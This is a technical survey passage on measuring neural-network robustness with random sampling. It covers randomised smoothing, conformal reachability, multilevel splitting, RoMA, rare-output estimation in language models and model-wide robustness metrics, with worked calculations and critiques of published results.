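A network that rarely fails under random noise can still fail under the worst perturbation. Randomised smoothing uses the network's results under random noise to give a worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier, not the original network. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the most common class.

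Let p_A be the probability that the original network returns this class under the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above 50%, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ^(−1)(p_A)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ^(−1) is the inverse of Φ. For example, if p_A is 84.1%, then R = σ.

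The proof bounds how quickly p_A can fall as the image changes. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. For a given p_A, the probability falls fastest if a flat boundary separates correct from incorrect copies and the image moves straight towards it. In that case the probability becomes Φ(Φ^(−1)(p_A) − r/σ), which reaches 50% at r = R. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network, because a network with such a boundary would change its prediction just beyond R.

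The running example with c = 0.45 has this kind of boundary because the network fails everywhere to the right of x = 0.45. The formula therefore gives the true distance, R = 0.45, for every σ. With σ = 0.25, about 3,600 of 100,000 noisy copies fail. The exact binomial method at α = 0.1% lowers the estimate of p_A from 96.4% to 96.2%, which reduces the certified radius to about 0.444.

To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues first use 100 copies to guess the most common class. They then estimate a lower bound on p_A from 100,000 new copies with α = 0.1%. They use new copies because reusing the first 100 would make the class look more common than it is. If the bound is 50% or less, the program abstains.

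### The limit on the certified radius

Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed

σ · Φ^(−1)(α^(1/n))

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.1%, the limit on the certified radius is about 3.81σ. A million copies raise it only to about 4.35σ. In the running example with c = 0.6, no x causes an error at any distance, but with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the certified radius is about 0.95.

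The zero-failure rule gives the number of unanimous copies needed for each radius, with κ = 1 − Φ(r/σ):

| Radius r | σ | 2σ | 3σ | 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies needed at α = 0.1% | 40 | 301 | 5,114 | about 218,000 |

A larger σ extends the radius without requiring more copies, but the noise hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had 67% accuracy on unaltered images and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%.

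None of the reported certificates covers the full set of perturbations allowed by RobustBench's ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet, which is 4/255. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, larger than any of the reported radii.

### The cost of smoothing before and after deployment

In 2019, certification with 100,000 copies of each image took 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 42 hours, so the method is practical for an assessment.

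Computation after deployment is a greater obstacle, because the guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier and the car or scanner must run it for every prediction. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, whereas a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers an image every 0.033 seconds. The classifier also abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%, but each prediction took far more computation. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain often by pushing an image close to the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

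Newer hardware shortens these times, and newer statistical methods reduce the number of copies needed for certification. Voráček points out that an assessor usually wants to know only whether an image is robust at one particular radius. If this radius is σ and all copies agree, 40 are enough, so almost all the computation for a fixed 100,000 is unnecessary. His method uses confidence sequences to stop sampling once the answer is clear, and he proves that the number of copies it uses is optimal up to a constant factor. Images close to the limit still need many copies, as in any sampling test.

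*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies betting to continuous scores instead of votes. For each noisy copy, it subtracts the highest other score from the top class's score, then estimates the average difference with a confidence sequence. This keeps information that votes discard by counting a narrow win and a clear win equally. None of these improvements reduces the number of copies the deployed classifier needs for an ordinary prediction.

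### Conformal reachability

The methods so far ask whether a prediction changes. Conformal reachability instead uses random draws to build a region that contains most of the network's outputs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe the simplest version:

1. Draw some perturbed inputs and record the average and the spread of each output value.
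2. Draw m new inputs. For each, find the output value that lies furthest from its average relative to its spread, and use this distance as the score.
3. Sort the m scores and take the ℓ-th smallest as the limit.
4. Form a box that contains every output whose score is within the limit.

The coverage is the probability that the box contains the output for a new random input. The confidence that the coverage is at least 1 − κ comes from a beta distribution, which gives the same result as an exact binomial test. Setting ℓ = m gives the zero-failure rule, and leaving out the largest score corresponds to allowing one failure.

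*NNV3* uses 9,230 draws in an example with the object detector TinyYOLO, for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. The exact binomial method gives the same number for κ = 0.1% and α = 0.1% if one failure is allowed, and 6,905 if none are. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows that the conformal method reduces to robust scenario optimisation, an older way of deriving guarantees from random samples.

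The NNV tool checks whether its output region overlaps the unsafe outputs. If there is no overlap, the property holds for at least 99.9% of random inputs, with 99.9% confidence. The tool established three TinyYOLO properties this way, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. Unlike a sound verifier's region, this one may leave out some outputs, so an adversarial example can exist even if the check succeeds.

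For a single property, counting errors directly is simpler and at least as precise. If the region avoids all unsafe outputs and leaves out at most one of the 9,230 draws, then at most one draw was unsafe, and the binomial test would also have succeeded. The binomial test can also succeed when the region includes unsafe outputs that the network never produces. Conformal reachability is more useful when an assessor wants to check several properties with one region or use the region in a later step.

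### Medical scans and driving scenes

A single region also helps with segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Testing each of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 × 512 image separately would require dividing α among the tests. The conformal score covers all pixels at once, so one guarantee holds for the whole image.

A simple box is often too large for so many outputs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore collect up to 4,000 sample outputs, compress them to fewer dimensions, and form the smallest convex region that contains them. They replace each new output with the nearest point in that region and use the conformal method to bound the resulting error. They then enlarge the region by this bound to get the final region.

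With 8,000 random samples, the guarantee was 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence. Runs took an average of 5.6 minutes for a lung X-ray network with 14.8 million parameters and 18.3 minutes for a driving-scene network that takes 720 × 960 pixel images. These images are much closer to real use than most in VNN-COMP, although the guarantee is much weaker than a proof.

Hashemi and colleagues also compared the simple box with randomised smoothing on 200 street scenes. Depending on the noise and radius, two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39% of pixels undecided, while the conformal method left less than 0.08%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the smoothing certificates cover every change within the radius for a smoothed network, while the conformal ones cover only 99% of uniformly random changes for the original network.

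One would expect this low share of undecided pixels even from a network with little worst-case robustness, such as the ResNet-18 in *PRBench*. Hashemi and colleagues suggest extending the method to the worst of several distributions, with a modest increase in computation, but leave this to future work.

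## Can very rare failures be measured affordably?

An assessor using the zero-failure rule needs about 3 billion draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an input's failure rate is at most 10^(−9). At 7 milliseconds per draw, the speed of the vision transformer in the PRoA experiments, this takes about eight months for one image. Estimating the rate takes more draws than bounding it. With n draws and a failure rate of p, the relative standard error of the failure count is roughly 1/√(np), so estimating a rate of 10^(−9) with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion draws.

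Methods that need less computation either steer the samples towards failures or extrapolate from samples that did not fail. Both rely on assumptions about the network that plain sampling does not need.

### How multilevel splitting works

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. The idea dates from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015), which calls the wider family importance splitting. Choose margins L_1 > L_2 > ... > L_K = 0 as levels. A perturbation with m ≤ 0 is also below every earlier level, so

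P(m ≤ 0) = P(m ≤ L_1) · P(m ≤ L_2 | m ≤ L_1) · ... · P(m ≤ 0 | m ≤ L_{K−1})

If every factor is 0.1, a failure rate of 10^(−12) takes twelve levels. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor, whereas plain sampling would need 10^12 draws to see one failure on average.

The difficulty is to obtain samples that are already below a level. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a version that chooses the levels as it runs:

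1. Draw N perturbations and compute their margins.
2. Set the next level so that the tenth of the samples with the lowest margins are at or below it. Keep these and discard the rest.
3. Pick N copies at random from the survivors.
4. Move each copy by M small random steps. Under a uniform distribution, cancel any step that leaves the perturbation set or raises the margin above the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares of samples kept at each level.

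The random steps form a Markov chain, a process in which the next position depends only on the current one. After enough steps, the copies spread out until they resemble fresh draws from the region below the level. Without these steps, the population would soon consist of duplicates of a few early samples.

The algorithm takes about N·M·K forward passes, or 120 million with N = 10,000, M = 1,000 and K = 12 levels. If the samples at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 93 trillion draws for the same precision.

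On a robust network the level never reaches zero, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore set a floor, P_min. When the running estimate drops below it, the algorithm stops and returns a failure rate of zero.

### Results on real networks

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on networks of several sizes.

| Network | Plain sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
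| Car collision detector, six inputs | 10 billion draws, 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, two layers of 256 neurons | 5 billion draws, 20 minutes | A few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, 2 million parameters | 5 million draws, 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the collision detector's 500 properties could fail. Splitting found a counterexample for each of them. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest, despite 10 billion draws. Both methods correctly found no failures for the other 328 properties.

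Larger inputs needed more random steps. On MNIST, M = 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and M = 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values, needed more steps for similar accuracy. Keeping half of the samples at each level instead of a tenth biased the estimates for the rarer events.

In another experiment, the team tracked an MNIST network's robustness during certified training with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. Robustness at 0.2 improved, but robustness at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. The convex verifier used in the training method ran out of GPU memory at both larger limits.

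The evidence for accuracy is limited to failures common enough to count by plain sampling. For the collision detector, the detailed comparison used properties with failure rates above about 3 in 10 million. The MNIST experiment set P_min at e^(−250), or about 10^(−109). Plain sampling cannot check probabilities that small, so the evidence for those estimates is that repeated runs agree and the results stabilize as M grows.

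### Splitting as a hypothesis test

An assessor often needs only to decide whether p is below a limit. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) designed a test for this with an explicit error level α, which the method of Webb and colleagues lacks. The test's limit, p_c, plays the role of the tolerance κ.

The Last Particle algorithm replaces one sample at a time. In each iteration, it removes the sample with the highest margin and makes that margin the new level. It then copies one of the other samples and moves the copy by t random steps that stay below the level. If every sample has failed before iteration m, the test does not certify the input. Otherwise, it certifies the input after m iterations.

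If each replacement is an independent draw from the region below the level, the number of iterations before the level reaches zero follows a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p). For N = 2 and p = 10^(−30), the mean is about 138. If the test certifies an input only after m = 167 iterations, the chance of wrongly certifying one with this failure rate is 1%. The number of iterations grows with the logarithm of 1/p_c, whereas the number of plain draws grows with 1/p_c itself.

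The guarantee is non-asymptotic, so it holds for any number of samples, even two. But it is exact only if the replacements are independent, and real replacements start as copies. Tit and colleagues prove that the error from copying shrinks exponentially as the number of random steps, t, grows, if the steps can reach every part of the space with some minimum probability density. The required t depends on the network, and their experiments on real networks used 20 or 40 steps.

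Using only two samples also makes the test imprecise. For p_c = 10^(−30) and α = 1%, an input needs a failure rate of about 10^(−40) to have a 90% chance of certification. With 20 samples, a failure rate of about 10^(−33) is enough, but the test takes 1,470 iterations instead of 167.

With two samples and t = 50, the test for 10^(−30) takes at most about 8,400 forward passes. The splitting algorithm of Webb and colleagues would take about 30 million with N = M = 1,000, though it would return a much more precise estimate.

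Tit and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks on 100 correctly classified images each, with p_c = 10^(−15) and uniform noise under an ℓ∞ limit.

| Network | Limit | Forward passes | Seconds | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 1,388 | 20.78 | 71% |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 1,037 | 14.5 | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 1,537 | 33.86 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 1,160 | 25.51 | 59% |

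A strong attack would probably still find errors around many of the certified images, as AutoAttack did for the ResNet-18 that withstood random noise. Such errors can occupy far less than 10^(−15) of the perturbation set.

All these methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) proposes an estimator that also uses gradients. These can speed up the search, but computing them requires access to the network's weights.

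### When splitting misses a failure region

Splitting works if moving to inputs with lower margins brings the samples closer to the failures. For example, a network with one input in [−1, 1] might have a margin of 0.6 up to x = 0, which then falls steadily to 0.1 at x = 1. If the margin also drops below zero in an interval of width 2 × 10^(−9) near x = −0.8, the failure rate under a uniform distribution is 10^(−9).

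The first level keeps only samples with x above about 0.8, and the second only those above 0.98. The samples concentrate near x = 1, where the margin never falls below 0.1. After 35 levels the estimate is 10^(−35), but the true rate is 10^(−9). The notch is too narrow for 10,000 initial draws to hit, and small random steps never cross from one side to the other, so repeated runs would give nearly the same wrong estimate.

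A disconnected failure region causes no trouble if some early samples land in the area around it and the margin there is low enough for them to survive. This is another reason the number of samples matters. If the failures lie in an area that covers 10% of the perturbation set and the steps cannot cross into it, two initial samples both miss the area 81% of the time, while ten thousand almost never all miss it. With N = 2, each replacement is also a copy of the only other sample, so the whole population soon descends from one starting point.

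This may have happened on ACAS Xu, a set of small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Tit and colleagues ran Last Particle with N = 2, t = 40 and p_c = 10^(−50) on 225 combinations of network and property. The test certified nine cases that a complete verifier had rejected. The researchers attribute the errors to p_c being too high, and note that ten runs gave identical decisions.

That explanation is hard to accept because these networks have five inputs, so a region with a probability of 10^(−50) would span on average about 10^(−10) of each input's range, which is finer than single-precision arithmetic can usually resolve. A missed region would explain the errors at least as well, and also why all ten runs agreed.

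Later work found a similar problem in language models. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a method that makes small random changes to a generated text and uses a score to guide them. The method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10^(−5). They attribute this to the small size of the changes, which makes isolated groups of failures hard to reach.

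### RoMA and the shape of the tail

Extrapolation avoids searching for failures altogether. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate the failure rate from how close ordinary samples come to failing. Their method needs only the network's confidence scores, the outputs that people usually read as class probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Draw about 1,000 perturbations and record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class.
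2. Use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. This test pays particular attention to the tails.
3. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score s by (s^λ − 1)/λ, or by ln s if λ = 0. The software chooses the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal distribution.
4. Repeat the normality test, and report a failure of the method if the scores still do not pass.
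5. Compute the average and standard deviation, and read off the probability that a normal variable exceeds a threshold δ.

Levy and Katz set the confidence threshold δ to 60%, so only confident errors count. They argue that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when confidence is low. In one of their examples, the scores average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure rate of about 4%.

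Testing a VGG-16 network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04, took 37 minutes. Fewer than 13% of images had normally distributed raw scores, but with the scores transformed, the method completed on 90.48% of images. The method failed more often when the perturbation limit was very small or very large. The table shows the average failure rate for each class.

| Truck | Car | Airplane | Horse | Deer | Frog | Ship | Dog | Bird | Cat |
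|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61% | 0.63% | 0.86% | 1.39% | 1.41% | 1.48% | 1.61% | 2.77% | 2.77% | 2.89% |

The rate for cats is almost five times that for trucks. Such differences could matter in use, and Levy and Katz suggest requiring more robustness for stop signs than for parking signs. But the averages leave out the 9.5% of images on which the method failed, and including them could change the ranking.

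Counting failures directly could have produced the same table. With about a million perturbations per class, even a failure rate of 0.6% gives about 6,000 failures. Counting would also have covered the omitted images. RoMA's extrapolation saves computation only when failures are too rare to count, and these class averages do not test it in that case.

### What a wrong tail would cost

Suppose a network's scores follow a normal distribution for most perturbations, with the threshold six standard deviations above the average. RoMA would estimate a failure rate of 10^(−9). Now suppose one perturbation in 10,000 makes the network behave differently and causes a confident error. A sample of 1,000 contains no such perturbation 90% of the time. The sampled scores then pass the normality test, and RoMA's estimate is still 10^(−9), although the true rate is 100,000 times as high.

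Levy and Katz say that the Anderson–Darling test guarantees sound results, but it cannot do so in this example because the sample contains no trace of the second behaviour. Passing the test shows only that the observed scores are compatible with a normal distribution, and 1,000 draws rarely reach beyond about three standard deviations.

Even if the distribution is normal, random errors in the average and standard deviation make the estimate uncertain. With 1,000 scores and a true rate of 10^(−9), estimates would typically range from about 2 × 10^(−10) to 5 × 10^(−9). This error is small compared with that from a wrong tail, but the algorithm does not report it.

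In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with an exact method that divides the input space and measures the share of it that causes errors. On six small networks, the results differed by at most one percentage point. The networks' failure rates ranged from about 10% to 95%, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about rare failures. On five ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes, while the exact method had not finished after 24 hours.

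The same team applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Both versions classified the sentiment of 1,821 sentences, in which the team replaced words with others of similar meaning. The scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other, and average robustness was about 97% for both.

For typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. Levy and colleagues still computed a robustness of 94.44% for the better version from a sample of 500 sentences, close to the 94.61% from an exhaustive test of all single-letter replacements. This agreement shows that sampling works without a normal distribution when failures are common, but not that the tail of a normal distribution gives accurate estimates of rare failures.

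### What each saving depends on

The table compares the computation each method uses for one input and a limit of 10^(−9). The first and third rows use α = 5%, while the other two methods do not provide an error level.

| Method | Forward passes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling without failures | 3 billion | Independent draws |
| Splitting with N = 10,000 and M = 1,000 | 90 million | Low margins lead to the failures, and the random steps spread the samples well |
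| Last Particle with N = 2 and t = 40 | 2,100 | The same, starting from only two samples |
| RoMA | 1,000 | The tail has the same shape as the observed scores |

An assessor can ensure that draws are independent, but cannot confirm the other assumptions from the same run. Using more random steps, larger populations and different starting points can expose some errors in splitting. With RoMA, an assessor can detect that the tail differs from the model only once the sample includes draws from that tail. If none of 1,000 draws fails, an assessor can set an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate at α = 5% without assuming anything about the network. The claim that the rate is below 10^(−9) depends almost entirely on the model of the tail.

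### Rare outputs of language models

Most recent work on rare failures concerns language models, where developers worry about events that may occur once in a billion outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares extrapolation from the network's internal values with importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes failures more likely. To correct for the altered distribution, importance sampling gives each failure y the weight

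w(y) = p(y) / q(y)

where p(y) is its original probability and q(y) its probability under the new distribution. The average weight, counting non-failures as zero, estimates the failure rate. If q makes an important kind of failure too unlikely, most runs miss it and a few give it an enormous weight. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that a poorly designed version can be much worse than plain sampling.

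*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5) in small language models. Importance sampling over input texts often found no example of the output and so estimated its probability as zero. An extrapolation method that recombines parts of the model's internal values as if they were independent tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest outputs.

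Parulekar and Liu instead applied splitting to the internal values. This avoids searching through text, but the random steps must follow a distribution fitted to those values, so a poor fit biases the estimate. When they penalised errors in both directions about equally, splitting scored better than extrapolation on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation could score better because its estimates were too high. An assessor who fears missing a dangerous failure has reason to prefer overestimates.

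Language models also allow a form of splitting that needs no Markov-chain steps. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause the generation of many texts at intervals and group the unfinished texts by a score. They copy texts in sparse groups, drop some in crowded ones, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The copies diverge on their own because the model chooses the next tokens at random. The estimate is correct on average for any score, but a poor score makes individual runs unreliable.

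The team estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story from one prompt. Plain sampling gave a probability of 1.24 × 10^(−5). The table shows results over repeated runs of 14,336 samples each. A gain below 1 means the method needs more samples than plain sampling to reach the same precision.

| Score used for grouping | Average estimate | Runs that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
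| Random | 2.14 × 10^(−5) | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity so far | 1.86 × 10^(−5) | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Internal values at first, then toxicity | 1.29 × 10^(−5) | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The best version only halves the number of samples needed. The reference value is also imprecise. At this rate, about a million plain samples contain only 13 toxic stories, which gives a standard error of about 28%, so the small differences between the better estimates and the reference mean little.

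Yang and colleagues report much larger gains from importance sampling. They adjust a model's weights so that it produces the rare event more often, then correct the results with w(y). Even counting the computation for training, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for one family of events with probabilities between 10^(−7) and 10^(−9). After training, each estimate took only 128 samples from the altered model, a version of GPT-2 with about 120 million parameters. For events below 10^(−7), 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

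An error of this size may be acceptable if the estimate is far below the limit. Yang and colleagues could measure the error because they chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently. To run a similar check, assessors of image classifiers could add failure regions of known size to a copy of the network, including some as isolated as the notch at x = −0.8, and record how often each method finds them.

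## Can one number describe the robustness of a whole model?

A model-wide score can be the average failure rate across inputs or the number of inputs whose failure rate is within a tolerance. It may also exclude inputs that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. These choices can change which of two networks looks more robust.

### Mu and Lim's binomial metric

In 2024, Mu and Lim proposed counting the inputs whose failure rate is at most κ. For each test image, they draw random perturbations until an exact binomial test shows whether the failure rate is above or below κ. They then correct the share of accepted images for errors in the binomial test and report a lower bound.

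The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for κ = 0.01%. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training, and PRL stands for probabilistically robust learning, which trains on random perturbations. The last column is the metric divided by the accuracy, which gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that meet the tolerance.

| Training | Accuracy | Withstands PGD | Binomial metric | Metric ÷ accuracy |
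|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 84.20% | 89.2% |
| Ordinary, augmented data | 94.21% | 1.08% | 84.15% | 89.3% |
| FGSM | 84.96% | 43.50% | 83.50% | 98.3% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.90% | 98.2% |
| TRADES | 80.42% | 48.54% | 79.12% | 98.4% |
| MART | 81.54% | 48.90% | 80.21% | 98.4% |
| PRL | 93.82% | 0.71% | 90.63% | 96.6% |

The attack and the metric rank the networks in almost opposite orders. PRL ranks last under attack but first on the metric, while MART drops from first to sixth.

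Accuracy explains most of this reversal. The ordinarily trained network starts ten points more accurate than the PGD-trained one. Random noise lowers its accuracy by 10.18 points and the PGD network's by only 1.48, so it still finishes 1.3 points ahead. Its initial lead makes almost no difference under attack, because the attack finds an error near almost every image.

As written, the metric's formula counts an image as robust even if the network keeps giving it the same wrong label under noise, but the results suggest that the experiment treated such images as failures. Otherwise, the adversarially trained networks, whose predictions rarely change under noise, should have scored well above their accuracy.

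Mu and Lim's claim that the method needs less computation than traditional ones is doubtful at such a strict tolerance. Even with α = 5%, the zero-failure rule requires about 30,000 forward passes per image, more than three times as many passes as AutoAttack makes in total on an image that withstands it. The paper gives neither α nor the number of draws, so readers cannot check whether the test could detect failure rates this low.

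### Correcting for test errors

A binomial test sometimes accepts an input that exceeds the tolerance or rejects one that meets it. Let a be the rate of false acceptances, b the rate of false rejections, and q the true share of inputs that meet the tolerance. The test then accepts a share

P(w) = (1 − b)·q + a·(1 − q)

Solving for q gives

q = (P(w) − a) / (1 − a − b)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Mu and Lim's version has a sign error in the denominator, which reads 1 + a − b. If q = 90% and a = b = 5%, the test accepts 86% of inputs. From that figure, the correct formula recovers 90%, but the published one gives 81%.

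The error does less harm to their final bounds. Mu and Lim know only that a and b are at most α, and they derive

(P(w) − α)/(1 + α) < q < P(w)/(1 − α)

The upper bound is correct. The lowest value of q consistent with the test is (P(w) − α)/(1 − α), reached when a = α and b = 0. The paper's lower bound is smaller than this, so it is valid but loose. In the example, it is 77.1%, while the tight bound is 85.3%. At α = 5%, even a network that passed the test on every image could not score above 90.48%. PRL scored 90.63%, so α must have been below 5%.

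Both versions are also pessimistic because they assume the worst error rate for every input. An input with twice the permitted failure rate passes a zero-failure test at α = 5% only about 0.25% of the time. However, a and b stay below α only if the test accounts for repeated checks of the data. Mu and Lim increase the sample until one side rejects, which makes an ordinary binomial test invalid.

The bounds also don't account for the test images being a sample. With 10,000 images and a score of 84.20%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points. The 0.05-point gap between the two ordinary networks, about five images, is too small to distinguish them. An assessor can include this error by first computing a lower confidence limit for P(w), which here is about 0.6 points below the observed value, and then applying the correction to that limit.

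### Probabilistically robust learning and PRBench

Robey and colleagues introduced PRL in 2022 as a compromise between training on average noise and training on the worst perturbation. It minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the loss, which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of random perturbations. When ρ is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average loss, and as ρ shrinks, it approaches the worst-case loss.

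In the running example with c = 0.45, if the loss is −m and every x in [−1, 1] is equally likely, the average loss is −0.26, which looks safe. But the average loss over the worst quarter of inputs is 0.05, the same as the worst case, because the margin is −0.05 for every x from 0.5 upwards.

For *PRBench*, the first benchmark dedicated to probabilistic robustness, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 networks on seven datasets. The table shows some of their ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of radius 0.03 and κ = 1%. Their robustness figure leaves out images that the network misclassifies without noise, so the last column multiplies it by the accuracy to count these images as failures.

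| Training | Accuracy | Withstands a 20-step attack | Within tolerance, of correct images | Within tolerance, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| PRL | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 49.18% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 47.06% | 98.14% | 85.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.39% | 98.24% | 84.8% |

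KL-PGD is a variant in which the attack searches for the largest change in the predicted probabilities, regardless of the true class. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it.

The PGD network keeps 98.01% of correctly classified images within the tolerance, compared with 89.82% for the ordinary network. When the percentage is calculated over all images, the ordinary network leads the PGD network by three percentage points, and the network trained on uniform noise ranks first. Training on uniform noise takes 3 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD, 61 for PRL and 160 for AT-PR.

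Zhang and colleagues justify leaving out misclassified images by citing earlier work that gives such images a robustness of zero, but that is a reason to count them as failures. Their attack scores, by contrast, include all test images. They report that the PGD network's average probability of a correct prediction under noise is 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images. Its test score is 99.63%, so the training score would have to be 111% if both covered only correctly classified images. The drop makes sense if the comparison includes misclassified images.

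For deployment, the share of all images is more useful because it also counts errors on clean images, and a car can misread a sign even when the image is clean. An assessor who prefers the other figure should at least report accuracy next to it.

The ranking also depends on the amount of noise. At a radius of 0.12, again counting misclassified images as failures, the average probability of a correct prediction is 44.6% for ordinary training, 66.4% for uniform-noise training, 79.5% for PGD and 82.9% for KL-PGD. A network that does best under slight noise can therefore be a poor choice for a noisier sensor.

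PRL does much worse in *PRBench* than in Mu and Lim's table, where it led by more than six points. When all images are counted, it finishes behind ordinary training. Its accuracy is 33.45% under one 20-step attack but 0.0% under another with a different loss, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness may be largely unnecessary in practice, because adversarial training already improves it. In the table, this holds for correctly classified images and for strong noise, but not for slight noise when all images are counted.

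*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, takes the opposite view and offers a new method of this kind. Its theory rests on a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which the paper expresses through the distance between two distributions. The algebra simplifies to a statement about the average loss. Whenever the network errs, the correct class has a probability of at most 50%, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2. Therefore

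p(x) ≤ (average loss under the noise) / ln 2

For example, an average loss of 0.035 guarantees a failure rate of at most about 5%. Ordinary training on noise is also meant to lower this average, but the new method chooses its samples differently. It searches for perturbations with a high loss, then gives the most extreme ones the least weight to correct for the search. Its developers report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

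### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim returned to the problem in 2025 with a metric that doesn't depend on κ or α. Tower robustness is the probability of a correct prediction when both the input and its perturbation are random:

TR = E[ 1 − p(x) ]

Tower robustness is the accuracy on a test set with random noise added to every image. It is named after the tower law of probability, by which the overall average equals the average of the averages around each input. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness because, if an input is proven robust, the model classifies it correctly under all the noise in its perturbation set.

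Mu and Lim bound the metric using q, the share of inputs with a failure rate of at most κ. Each of these inputs is correct for at least 1 − κ of its perturbations, and each of the others fails for more than κ of them. This gives

(1 − κ)·q ≤ TR ≤ 1 − κ·(1 − q)

If q = 90% and κ = 1%, tower robustness is between 89.1% and 99.9%. Because q is unknown, Mu and Lim replace it with the bounds from their correction for test errors, which widens the range. At their default setting of κ = α = 10%, the lower bound is at most 73.6% and the upper bound is at least 90%.

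A developer can raise the share of inputs with p(x) ≤ κ simply by choosing a larger κ. The lower bound solves this problem with the factor 1 − κ, which penalises a larger κ, and it holds for any κ fixed in advance. Mu and Lim observed that the bound tends to rise as κ falls, but this is not a general rule. If every input fails 5% of the time, the bound without test errors is 90% for κ = 10% and zero for κ = 1%.

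They computed the bounds for networks from six training methods on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. PRL had the highest lower bound, at over 90.6%, and PGD was second, at just above 80%. A network with certified training had one of the lowest. In their 2024 table, ordinary training had ranked above PGD.

### A simpler way to estimate it

An assessor can estimate tower robustness without these bounds. The procedure is to add one random perturbation to each of 10,000 independent test inputs and count the correct predictions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin of error is

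√( ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 10,000) ) ≈ 1.4 points

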